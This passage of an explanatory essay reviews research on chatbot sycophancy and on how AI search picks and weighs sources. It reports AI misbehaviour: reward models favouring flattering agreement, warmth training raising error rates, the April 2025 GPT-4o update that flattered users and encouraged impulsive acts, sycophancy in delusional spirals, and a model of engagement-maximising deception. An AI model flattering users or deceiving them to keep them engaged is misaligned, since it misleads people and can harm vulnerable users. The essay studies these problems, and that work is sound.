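To create conflicts between agreement and accuracy, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions and wrote messages in which a user stated one of them. They then compared replies that agreed with replies that corrected the user. The agreeing replies were very persuasive, because a reward model had picked each from 4,096 attempts. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually gave a higher score to a correction that explained the user's mistake, but for the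 hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time.

Crowdworkers showed a similar pattern. They tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder, probably because they couldn't tell which reply was right. They were judging replies to somebody else and had no web access. A company that collected more ratings from such people would measure the same mistaken preference more precisely.

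Using the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies reduced two kinds of sycophancy: changing an answer to fit the user's opinion, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during reinforcement learning, repeating such mistakes became more common, and so did giving kinder feedback on work that the user liked. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that earlier stages of training probably contribute too. Claude 2 is long out of date, but raters who cannot check an answer are a problem whichever model they rate.

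### The cost of warmth

A chatbot may become less accurate even if its training rewards only a friendly manner. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping the content the same. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies, and tested them on general knowledge, medicine, conspiracy theories and the common falsehoods in TruthfulQA.

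The study's abstract gives an increase in error rates of 10 to 30 percentage points, but most of the averages are lower. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
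| The question and a false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an expression of emotion | 12.1 |

Error rates rose by 8.4 percentage points on TruthfulQA and 8.6 on the medical questions. These increases are large relative to the original models' error rates, which ranged from 4% to 35%. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's 2026 summary of the study, most models identify the claim that coughing prevents heart attacks as a hoax, but a warm model called coughing "an interesting response".

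The controls are good evidence that warmth was responsible. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, the models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic hardly changed, except that the smallest model's knowledge score fell, so a developer who ran only those tests would probably miss the problem. Simply instructing a model to be warm had a weaker and less consistent effect.

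These models learned by imitation, and nobody rewarded them for pleasing users. Meta's reward for hearts also produced a warmer tone, so such a reward could reduce accuracy by making a model warmer, even if users never preferred a false answer. However, the two training methods differ, and a developer could reward warmth and accuracy together.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of this kind was an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

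OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the sycophancy to too much weight on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that ChatGPT's training combined several reward signals, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

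This explanation is plausible, but the posts include no measurements that separate the effect of the new reward from the effects of the other changes. OpenAI wrote only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift.

The update generally scored well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, although they complained more about tone and style than sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems but did not require models to be tested for sycophancy before release. The company gave the good results more weight than the testers' vague doubts and released the update.

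The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem, because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that training had just begun to reward. If users rate flattery highly, a more flattering model will do well in both training and the test. An independent measure, such as a set of questions with false premises, would have been more likely to catch it.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems, including hallucination and deception, as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better proxy for truth than a quick thumbs-up,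 but people can remain satisfied with a false belief for years.

In a comment reproduced in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, former OpenAI researcher Ryan Lowe called it risky to include thumbs-up data in training at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI still considered the signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

### The case for learning from users

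Developers have good reasons to want this information. Paid annotators follow guidelines written by researchers and may not know what a teacher in Lagos or a programmer in Lima needs from a chatbot. Han and colleagues argue that users' own reactions can correct for this. They also found that the rewards for hearts and helpfulness mostly went together, and that hearts conflicted mainly with safety.

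Some of the improvements in CharacterFlywheel were plainly useful. Between the first and last versions, needless refusals on user traffic fell from over 20% to under 5%. The team also found in its traffic that the model was answering Hindi speakers in English, an error anyone can recognize without judging whether the answer is true. Further training on such failures reduced them from 75% to 1.5% on a hard test set.

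Meta also argues that people who give hearts tend to come back. New users had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week for each increase of ten percentage points in the share of replies they marked with a heart. The odds were 5% higher for the same increase in thumbs-up and 7% lower for thumbs-down. The analysis accounted for how much people used the chatbot on their first day, but someone who already likes chatbots may both give more hearts and return more often. People may also return for things that aren't useful, so returning doesn't by itself show that the chatbot is useful.

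People sometimes spend a long time in harmful conversations with chatbots. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from 19 users who had reportedly been harmed by chatbot use and whose conversations showed signs of delusion. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages had markers of sycophancy. Conversations tended to continue for much longer after messages that expressed romantic interest or friendship. Training that rewarded time spent would have scored these conversations highly. The sample came largely from a support group and press coverage, so it cannot show how common such cases are or whether the chatbots caused the delusions.

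Pahuja, Guo and Syed (2026) offer a theoretical defence of engagement in *Sweet Little Lies*. In their model, a chatbot that offers emotional support can detect whether a user needs it, but the user is unsure. Suppose 30% of users need support, and users keep talking only if they think there is at least a 50% chance they need it. A chatbot designed to maximise engagement would tell everyone who needs support, and 43% of those who don't, that they need it. Anyone told this has exactly a 50% chance of needing support, which is just enough to keep them talking, so 60% of users stay.

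Pahuja and colleagues conclude that such deception leaves users no worse off than if the chatbot gave no information. With these numbers, the average user's payoff is 0.35 in both cases. A chatbot that always told the truth would raise it to 0.50, because those who needed support would stay and everyone else would leave. Users therefore get 30% less from a chatbot that maximizes engagement than from an honest one. The gap is smaller when users have good information of their own, since the chatbot must then exaggerate less to be believed.

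## Which sources AI search finds and cites

A search-grounded model answers partly from web pages, so its accuracy depends on which pages it receives. Popularity can affect the selection of those pages at several points.

### From question to citation

Someone might ask whether a magnetic bracelet would help arthritis in the hands and whether it is safe with a pacemaker. The model turns the question into search queries. According to Search Engine Journal, Google's Nikola Todorovic said AI Overviews split a complex question into several queries, run them in parallel, retrieve results for each and combine these into one answer. For each query, an index (a searchable store of pages that software collected earlier) returns a ranked list. The model receives text from some of these pages, writes an answer and links to some of them. If the pages disagree, the model has to weigh them using only the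 text it received.

Users see the answer and the links, but usually not the search queries or the ranked pages behind them. To study these, Chen and Koudas collected 90 days of answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity to 651 questions about American home internet for *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026). They then repeated the questions in a way that revealed both. Every page that ChatGPT cited came from its own search, mostly from near the top of the results. These results matched the queries in meaning but almost never included the pages that Google or Bing returned.

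Among pages on the same website, retrieval explained 32% of the variation in how often ChatGPT cited them. Page properties such as length, headings and how well the page matched the questions explained only 2.8%. ChatGPT wrote new queries for every answer, so the pages it chose changed over time. Ten weeks later, only 14% of the variation between pages was still the same.

ChatGPT also put brand names from its training text into its search queries, so a name that is common in that text can influence which pages the model receives. Chen and Koudas used small, cheap versions of the models, and larger ones may search differently.

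### PageRank

A search engine has to rank matching pages. One way is PageRank, the link-based measure that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, described in 1998.

Imagine a reader who clicks at random. With probability d, usually 0.85, she follows one of the links on the current page. Otherwise she jumps to any page on the web. A page's PageRank, R, is the share of her time that she spends there in the long run:

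R(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ R(q)/L(q), summed over every page q that links to p

N is the number of pages on the web and L(q) is the number of links on page q.

In an example web of five pages, two blogs each link to a bracelet shop and a newspaper. The shop and a hospital each link to the newspaper, which links only to the hospital. The reader spends 3% of her time on each blog, about 6% at the shop, 46% at the newspaper and 42% at the hospital. One link from the newspaper raises the hospital's share far more than two links from obscure blogs raise the shop's. The formula takes no account of what the pages say about magnets, so if the newspaper linked to the shop instead, the shop would get 45% of her time and the hospital 3%.

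Google now combines links with many other signals. For health questions, it ranks academic and government sites above commercial ones (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026, *Does the Citation Matter?*). Google also tells website owners that ordinary search optimisation still matters for its AI features.

Pages that more websites link to seem to get more citations in AI search, at least from Gemini. Chen and Koudas counted how many websites linked to each page and compared pages on the same site. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of linking websites was associated with 34% more citations by Gemini but only 4% more by ChatGPT. They counted the links after the AI systems had cited the pages, so the citations may have led to some of the links.

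### Whether AI search favours popular sites

Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, found that AI search uses popular sites less often than ordinary search does. In December 2025 they sent 11,500 queries to ordinary Google search, recorded any AI Overview that appeared, and put the same queries to Gemini 2.5 Flash with search switched on. The queries included real searches, shopping questions, debate topics and requests for explanations.

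The popularity measure is Tranco, a website ranking designed for research. The table covers the 7,439 queries for which all three systems returned sources.

| Share from the 1,000 most popular sites | Ordinary search | AI Overviews | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top source | 52.7% | 40.0% | 32.6% |
| All sources | 37.8% | 36.5% | 27.9% |

AI Overviews used popular sites almost as much as ordinary search did, but put them first much less often. The order matters because an AI Overview shows only three sources unless the user asks for more. Still, more than a third of AI Overviews' sources came from just 1,000 sites, so popular sites are much more likely to be cited.

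Gemini cites popular sites less than ordinary search does partly because some publishers ask Google not to use their pages in Gemini. It never cited 21 well-known publishers that make this request, including the BBC, *Nature* and the *New York Times*. AI Overviews also cited such sites less, although the request doesn't apply to AI Overviews. When Grossman and colleagues accounted for these requests and the type of site, both AI systems were still less likely than ordinary search to use popular sites. They were also less likely to use government and educational sites.

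Google's own sites were an exception, since AI Overviews cited YouTube and google.com more often than ordinary search did. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found something similar in China, where the sources most visible in Baidu's AI overviews belonged mostly to Baidu. Ownership may explain this better than popularity does, though YouTube is also popular.

Google's *AI features and your website* presents the wider choice as an advantage because it gives "more types of sites" a chance to appear. Grossman and colleagues suspect that some errors come from using less popular sites, which outsiders are less likely to have checked. They suggest that AI search should rely more on popular and reputable sites, whereas the usual worry is that it relies too much on popularity.

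Another large audit, *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026), found the opposite. AI Overviews linked to the 1,000 most popular sites significantly more than ordinary search did, and to less popular sites significantly less. This comparison covers all sources, for which Grossman and colleagues found a gap of only 1.3 points. Differences in method could easily reverse a gap that small.

The studies differed in several ways. Aral and colleagues measured popularity by how often devices looked up a site's address on a network run by the networking equipment maker Cisco. They also searched from up to 243 countries, while Grossman and colleagues simulated a phone in New Jersey. In many countries, ordinary results may include local sites that AI Overviews leave out. The larger gap in the top source doesn't conflict with Aral and colleagues' findings.

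### Whether the cited sites are credible

A site's popularity doesn't establish its credibility, because a popular site can be unreliable and an obscure one excellent. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending queries over 40 days in March and April 2026. Google showed an AI Overview for 13.7% of them. The researchers scored the credibility of the cited sites from 0 to 1, using a measure that combines several sets of news-site ratings. Reuters scores 1.000 and Facebook 0.407.

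Sites cited in AI Overviews had an average score of 0.732, compared with 0.611 for sites on the first page of ordinary results. Users mostly look at the top of that page, so Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with only the first few links. The scores for AI Overviews change slightly in the table because the number of queries with rated links differs.

| Part of the first page | AI Overview sources | Ordinary results |
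|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three links | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five links | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten links | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

The top three ordinary results were slightly more credible than the sources in AI Overviews. AI Overviews' sources were more credible than the full page of results, mainly because the results below the top three were poor. The researchers collected about 32 links per page, and half of them led to platforms such as YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, compared with 14% of the links in AI Overviews.

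Of the sites that AI Overviews cited, 29.8% did not appear on the first page of results. These sites scored no worse on average (0.757) than the cited sites that did appear (0.724). Splitting a question into several queries could explain many of these absences. A page about pacemakers and magnets might rank first for one of the model's queries but not reach the first page for the user's question.

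By contrast, an audit by Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited significantly fewer high-credibility sites and more low-credibility ones than ordinary search did. Agnoli and colleagues also found a small disadvantage for AI Overviews when they put 3,611 health questions to Google. They scored pages on six criteria, such as whether a page names a qualified author and whether it discloses its funding. The pages that AI Overviews cited scored lower on four criteria and did not differ significantly on the other two.

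| Audit | Queries | Dates | Ordinary results in the comparison | More credible sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aral and colleagues | About 11,400, mostly from older collections of questions | October 2024 to November 2025 | First page | Ordinary search |
| Xu and colleagues | 55,393 trending searches, about half on sport | March to April 2026 | Whole first page, about 32 links | AI Overviews |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 3,611 health questions | September 2026 | Top five | Ordinary search, slightly |

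The choice of credibility ratings affects the results, but it cannot explain the whole disagreement. Aral and colleagues used ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, which covered only about a fifth of the sites in their results, and they counted medium-credibility sites as low. Xu and colleagues could score 60% of the links in AI Overviews and 49% of those on the first page. When they switched to Media Bias/Fact Check ratings, AI Overviews still scored higher. A third measure, based on links between news sites, showed no significant difference.

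The difference in queries probably explains more. Searches about a match or an awards show return many social media posts, which AI Overviews mostly leave out, and news outlets also cover these events widely. Nearly nine in ten of Aral and colleagues' queries came from three older collections of questions, which are less tied to current news. Ordinary results for such questions probably contain fewer social media posts, so leaving them out would help AI Overviews less.

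The comparison also depends on how much of the page counts as "ordinary results." In the audit by Xu and colleagues, ordinary search has a tiny lead when only the top five links are counted, similar to the one in health.

Google may also have improved its choice of sources between the audits. AI Overviews spread from 7 countries in 2024 to 229 in 2025, and the system was changing throughout. Nobody has rerun one audit's queries at the time of another, so the effects of the date and the queries can't be separated. The most recent audit, on health, still found a small disadvantage, so improvement over time probably isn't the whole explanation.

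For most users, then, the sources in an AI Overview are probably about as credible as the first few links below it.

### Whether the cited pages support the answer

A credible source is of little use if it doesn't contain the claim. Xu and colleagues used a language model to divide the AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and check each one against all the pages that the AI Overview cited. They found that 11.0% of the claims lacked support. The pages didn't mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, and conflicted with one another on 1.4%.

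Some of these failures come from the method. The researchers could not read social media posts, which may have supported some of the claims. If the posts supported all of those claims, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts were also hard to check because the cited pages had changed by the time the researchers collected them.

After correcting for their classifier's errors, Agnoli and colleagues estimated that the cited pages supported only 57% of the statements they could check, with a margin of about 12 points either way. Factual claims with no citation made up 21% of all statements. In one example, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the AI Overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

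About 95% of the health claims in the trending searches had support, so health as a topic doesn't explain the difference. But those searches were much simpler than the later audit's questions, which came from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, and averaged 44 words. The trending searches also produced only 74 AI Overviews about health. The standard of proof differed too, because Agnoli and colleagues checked each statement against the pages cited for it. A claim that appeared only in another of the AI Overview's sources would fail their check but pass the other study's.

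Health answers with more support were not more accurate. Agnoli and colleagues had a language model grade each AI Overview against criteria that physicians had written for that question. The grades were unrelated to how many statements had support, and AI Overviews with no citations did about as well as the others. For 2,065 of the questions, physicians had named specific inaccurate or harmful claims to avoid, and 22% of the AI Overviews for those questions made at least one of them.

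One possible explanation is that the model answers largely from its weights, and the sources it cites have little effect on the answer. If so, a claim's popularity in the training text still affects the answer after a search, and an audit of cited websites would miss that effect. Agnoli and colleagues could not test this because they didn't compare the answers with the same model's answers without a search.

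In other cases, a poor source clearly leads to a false answer. Before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, Grossman and colleagues found an AI Overview that named Paul as the winner. Of the several sources it cited, only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account made that claim.

### Whether AI search favours well-known brands

Audits of websites can miss another kind of popularity, because an answer can recommend a company without citing its site. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, studied 1,176 brands in insurance, travel, sport, and fashion and beauty. They measured each brand's popularity by how often people in Italy searched for its name on Google.

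Researchers put 80 shopping questions, such as which motorbike insurance to choose, to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar. They asked each question many times with search on and with search off, and collected 19,200 answers. Popular brands came up more often, by practically the same margin in both settings. A brand that people searched for ten times as often as another appeared in 0.87 more answers out of every 100 with search off, and 0.89 more with search on.

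Most of the brands appeared in very few answers, so these small effects can be large relative to how often a brand was mentioned. Among brands whose official site the researchers knew, the most popular fifth got 1.4 to 2.8 times as many mentions as the average brand when search was on, depending on the system. The audit included only brands that at least one system had mentioned five times or more, so it provides little evidence about brands that the models hardly ever mention.

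Searching the web didn't help lesser-known brands, even though it lets a model find companies that it learned little about in training. This may be partly because the model's existing knowledge shapes the search. When GPT-5.5 answered travel questions, 45% of its mentions of the most popular brands were of brands it had already named in its first round of searches, before it had seen any results, compared with 7% for the least popular brands. In insurance the shares were only 8% and 1%, so this cannot be the main explanation everywhere.

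The search results also had some influence. Answers to the same question tended to mention similar brands when they came from similar search queries. Almost all the brands that GPT-5.5 and Perplexity mentioned after a search appeared in at least one page that the search had returned, though this may be because the web and the model's training favour many of the same companies. Gemini searched for only 44% of the questions even with search on, so the comparison is a weaker test for Gemini.

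None of this shows that the models preferred a brand because it was popular. Popular insurers may offer better policies or sell in more places. Monaco and colleagues therefore held the product constant in an experiment. They gave four models five real product pages and asked for a ranking, with search off. On one page, they changed only the brand and product names.

With its real names, the page had an average rank of 3.21. With an invented brand and product name, its rank was 3.65, or 0.44 places lower. The invented brand accounted for 0.30 places of the drop and the invented product name for 0.14. Rewriting the page's text without changing the facts moved it by only about 0.02 places.

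The models seem to favour names they recognise, but how famous those names are seems to matter little. The researchers also put the names of two other real brands on the page, one at least four times as popular as the other. The better-known brand ranked only 0.05 places higher, which was not statistically significant. The lesser-known one still ranked 0.19 places above the invented brand.

This preference might be partly sensible, since a brand may be obscure for a good reason. But a company founded after the model was trained would look just as obscure.

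### Which senses of popularity the audits support

The audits don't show that AI search favours heavily visited websites more than ordinary search does. The best evidence about the top source suggests that AI search favours them less, while the evidence about all sources is mixed. Popular sites still get a large share of the citations, but most of that advantage already existed in ordinary search. The evidence on links is thinner. In one study, pages with more links got more citations from Gemini, but either could have caused the other.

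The case is stronger for well-known names. The shopping audit found the pattern in all three systems, and searching the web didn't weaken it. Since extra fame made almost no difference in the experiment, something else probably explains why the most popular brands get so many mentions. The models may produce those names first when none are supplied, whereas the experiment gave them pages that already contained every name. The quality and range of the brands' products may also play a part.

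None of these audits counted how many pages repeat a claim, so they cannot show whether AI search favours majority opinion. For the person asking about magnets, that repetition matters more than any one site's traffic, because if most of the pages that match the question come from shops, a system could avoid famous websites and still return the popular answer.

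## How a model decides what to believe among the pages it reads

An AI answer can match its source and still be wrong, as when it repeats a shop's claim that magnets relieve arthritis. Audits of AI search mostly check whether sources support the answers, because software can compare a sentence with a page but has no list of truths to check it against. Even if Google removed the 11.0% of claims that Xu and colleagues found unsupported, AI Overviews would still repeat the errors in their sources. Their accuracy also depends on how the model chooses between pages that disagree, and on whether it can tell when a page is a joke.

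### Training models to quote

Developers first trained chatbots to cite web pages partly to make human raters' work easier. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. The model could search Bing, open links and quote passages, and it wrote its answer from those quotes. Most of the questions came from ELI5. The team collected about 6,000 examples of people using the browser and 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers, and trained a reward model on most of the comparisons.

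Raters judged accuracy from the quoted passages because checking a claim this way is much easier than doing independent research, and raters agree more often. The best version of the model wrote 64 answers and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Raters preferred its answers 56% of the time over those of the people who had demonstrated the browser. On TruthfulQA, 75% of its answers were true and 54% were both true and informative, well above GPT-3's scores.

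Nakano and colleagues warned that their method rewards a model for picking references that raters will find convincing, even if these misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT, which usually accepted the assumptions built into a question. For example, when given a TruthfulQA question about whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish, WebGPT replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Citations also made its answers look more authoritative, which could lead people to rely on them too much.

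A few months later, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) measured the gap between an answer being supported by a source and being true. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* describes how they trained a model, GopherCite, to give an answer followed by a word-for-word quotation from a page that Google had returned. Raters marked whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. On a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google, 80% of the answers passed both tests.

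The team then had people judge one set of GopherCite's answers to TruthfulQA. Raters found 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported but only 22.4% truthful, so at least 36.9% were plausible, supported and false. The original Gopher model, which saw no web pages, was truthful 31.0% of the time. GopherCite scored lower partly because it gave fewer empty replies, and the share of answers that were both true and informative was nearly the same for both models.

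The false answers that Menick and colleagues published as examples quoted passages that were metaphorical, satirical or about a fictional world. The raters' comments suggest they could see the claims weren't true. Nobody had noticed the problem earlier because the training examples had not included such cases.

WebGPT may have done better than GopherCite on TruthfulQA because its raters were told to reward trustworthy sources, whereas GopherCite received pages regardless of source. Nakano and colleagues also credit Bing's filtering. The two systems differed in too many other ways for the comparison to show the cause.

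### What makes a page convincing

Searches often return pages that contradict each other. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected yes-or-no questions on which web pages disagree, such as whether aspartame causes cancer. They used Google to find pages on both sides and took the most relevant passage from each. Then they gave a model one "yes" passage and one "no" passage and asked it to answer the question using only those two passages.

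A passage's *win rate* is the share of such contests in which the model gives the answer the passage supports. If a "yes" passage is paired with ten "no" passages in turn and the model answers "yes" seven times, its win rate is 70%. The researchers ran each contest with the passages in both orders, because some models favour whichever passage comes first or last.

One study tested GPT-4, Claude Instant and three open models. A passage's reading level and the variety of its vocabulary did not predict its win rate, which is how often a model sided with it over a conflicting passage. The passage's similarity to the question, as scored by a separate model, was a strong predictor for every model except GPT-4.

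To test cause and effect, Wan and colleagues edited the "yes" passages and compared each edit with a control edit, which added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding scientific references or more information, or rewriting the passage in a neutral or technical style, left the win rate about the same or lowered it. Adding an opening line to say that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially, although the line contained no evidence.

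Ignoring an added reference is not always a mistake, since anyone can add one. But a preference for text that resembles the question could favour the wrong page about magnets. A shop may well title its page "Do magnetic bracelets help arthritis?", while a medical review uses the terms "static magnetic fields" and "osteoarthritis". The shop's page would match the question better regardless of the evidence.

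The models in this experiment are long out of date. They saw no web addresses or dates, so they had to judge reliability from the text alone. The researchers also asked models to rate how convincing single passages were. These ratings had little relation to the win rates, so asking a model what evidence it trusts is a poor way to find out what influences its answers.

### Named sources and repeated claims

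Models do use a source's name when they have it. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 open models two tables about an invented person, place or product. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two versions. Because the subjects were invented, the models could not rely on what they had learned in training.

The researchers measured how naming the sources changed the choice:

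preference = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, without sources)

P(A) is the probability the model gives to the version in table A. If P(A) rises from 0.50 to 0.60 when a government office backs A and a social media user backs B, the model's preference for the government office is 10 percentage points.

The models generally favoured government offices over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. This is direct evidence that a source's popularity can sway a model, at least when the input mentions it.

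Repetition had a larger effect on the models. Schuster and colleagues paired a government table with a conflicting claim from social media, presented in three ways. The accompanying table shows how much each presentation changed the models' average preference, compared with a baseline of one user against one government table.

| How the social media claim appeared | Change in preference (points) |
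|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 33.9 |
| One user, with the table printed twice | 30.0 |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 |

Whenever the table appeared twice, all 13 models switched to the social media claim. This is nearly the opposite of what Condorcet's theorem supports, because only independent witnesses add evidence. A model that behaves like this could be misled if a search returns several shops that paste in the same manufacturer's blurb.

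Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually did not restore the original ranking of sources. Training worked better. In one small model, Gemma 3 4B, training combined with a prompt about credibility cut the effect of repetition in these contests from 33.2 points to 7.2.

The largest of these models had 72 billion weights, and all of them had to answer without reasoning first. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested newer models on 500 invented scenarios. In one test, two sources disagreed. One had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record. Separately, they asked which claim it would choose, then swapped the two records and asked again.

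If there are only two possible answers and the records are a fair guide, the odds are seven to one in favour of the better source. A source that is right half the time adds no information. A model that always picked the likelier answer would therefore change its choice whenever the records were swapped, an effect of 100 points.

| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping the records | Effect of repeating a report | Effect of a second, independent record |
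|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | −23.0 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | −2.7 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 17.3 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 2.7 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | −7.0 | 20.0 |

All five models could identify the more reliable source, but reliability never affected Qwen3.8-27B's choice and rarely affected GPT-5.4's. In the scenarios behind the last two columns, the researchers varied how many reports backed a claim and where the reports came from. Repeating a report had little effect on most models, but it moved GPT-6 Sol away from the claim. All five responded more to two messengers with separate evidence than to two passing on the same evidence.

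These results are more encouraging than those of Schuster and colleagues, but the task was easier in that the scenarios made clear which messages came from the same original record. Shops seldom mention that they copied their text, so a model that discounts identified copies may still count unidentified ones on the web as separate evidence.

Some models can also identify the relevant facts but use them more when the prompt repeats them. For Qwen3.5-27B, the effect of swapping the records rose from 1.0 point to 25.6 when Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts after the scenario. It reached 64.4 when they organised the facts by source and added a rule for weighing evidence. The same model favoured whichever report came later in the text by about 44 points, while order had almost no effect on GPT-6 Sol. For some models, the order in which software lists the retrieved pages may therefore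 affect the answer more than who wrote them.

### Retrieved pages and earlier training

Experiments with invented facts exclude what a model learned in training, but a model asked about magnets has already read a great deal about them. Research that Wan and colleagues review found that models mostly accept a retrieved passage even when it conflicts with what they learned. Results for the psychology myths in the first section were more mixed. Gemini was misled far more often when it read a passage arguing for a myth, but Llama 4 became slightly more accurate. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that conflicting evidence tended to lower models' confidence in their answers, but not significantly.

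Grossman and colleagues tested Google's AI Overviews by making small changes to 200 queries, such as replacing "what is" with "what's". The more an Overview's sources changed, the more its wording changed, with a correlation of 0.62. This suggests that the retrieved pages shape the answer. However, the researchers compared only the wording, so an Overview could have reached the same conclusion in different words.

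When pages disagree, a model can describe the disagreement or explain that the question has no clear answer, instead of choosing a side. Schuster and colleagues tested models with the option "Can't be answered" and named no sources, so there was no basis for a choice. Nine of the 13 models still gave that option an average probability of 20% or less. In the audit by Grossman and colleagues, 33.4% of AI Overviews on debate questions, such as whether to restrict meat consumption to reduce global warming, opened with a yes or a no, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers. Google makes both systems, so the difference probably comes more from design choices than from what the technology can do.

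### What survives into the answer

A cited page may contribute a lot to an answer or almost nothing. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) put 11,000 real Google queries to several systems, including AI Overviews and GPT-4o-mini with and without search. For a sample of the answers, they had a model split the text into single claims. For each claim and each cited page, a second model estimated the probability that some passage on the page implied the claim. A page's *coverage* is its average probability across the claims.

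The table shows how many percentage points the coverage of each kind of page is above or below the average for all pages cited in the same answer.

| Kind of page | GPT-4o-mini with search | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | +2.6 | +5.4 |
| Government | −4.2 | −3.5 |
| Social media and forums | Almost never cited | −22.1 |
| Negative in tone | −3.7 (not significant) | −13.8 |
| Over 800 words | +3.9 | +4.6 |
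| Under 200 words | −13.4 | −17.7 |

AI Overviews cited forums such as Reddit and Quora fairly often but used relatively little of what people wrote there. The list of sources can therefore make an answer look as if it draws on a wider range of voices than it does.

The figures for length are less reliable because a long page has more passages, so at least one is more likely to match a claim by chance. When Huang and colleagues averaged over all of a page's passages instead of taking the best match, the disadvantage of short pages almost disappeared. Forum posts are often short, so taking the best match may exaggerate their disadvantage too.

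Answers also contained less hedging with search. Tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of the words in GPT-4o-mini's answers without search, 1.5% with search, and 1.0% in AI Overviews. Words expressing certainty also became rarer, but by a smaller proportion. Less hedging could be reasonable, because a model that has just found the relevant page has less need for it. But in both systems, pages with words such as "always" and "definitely" had higher coverage than other pages. On magnets, the shop's page is likely to sound more confident than one by a careful reviewer, who would write that the evidence is weak.

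### Glue on pizza

Coverage measures how much of an answer a page could support, but a single sentence from a page can make an answer wrong. In May 2024 Google made AI Overviews available to everyone in the United States. Within days, users were sharing one that recommended adding glue to pizza to make the cheese stick. Another claimed that eating rocks has health benefits, apparently based on an article in the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, according to Fortune (2024).

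Google's blog post about the errors, *AI Overviews*, attributes the glue advice to "sarcastic or troll-y content from discussion forums". MediaPost's *Google Blames 'Data Voids' For Nonsensical Search Results* traces some of the strange answers to joke comments that were about ten years old. Before the error about eating rocks became famous, practically nobody had asked Google how many to eat, and hardly anyone had written seriously about it. A geological software company had republished the satirical article on its website, and that page was one of the few that addressed the question. Google calls such a shortage of good pages a *data void*.

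Google says AI Overviews show only information backed by top search results, so they generally don't make things up as other chatbots might. But an answer backed by a source can still be false, as Menick and colleagues had found with satire two years earlier. The advice to eat rocks had a source, and the AI Overview linked to it correctly.

Neither answer repeated a common belief. Few people think glue belongs on pizza, so few had written that it doesn't. The claim about magnets has a milder version of this problem, since its critics have also written little.

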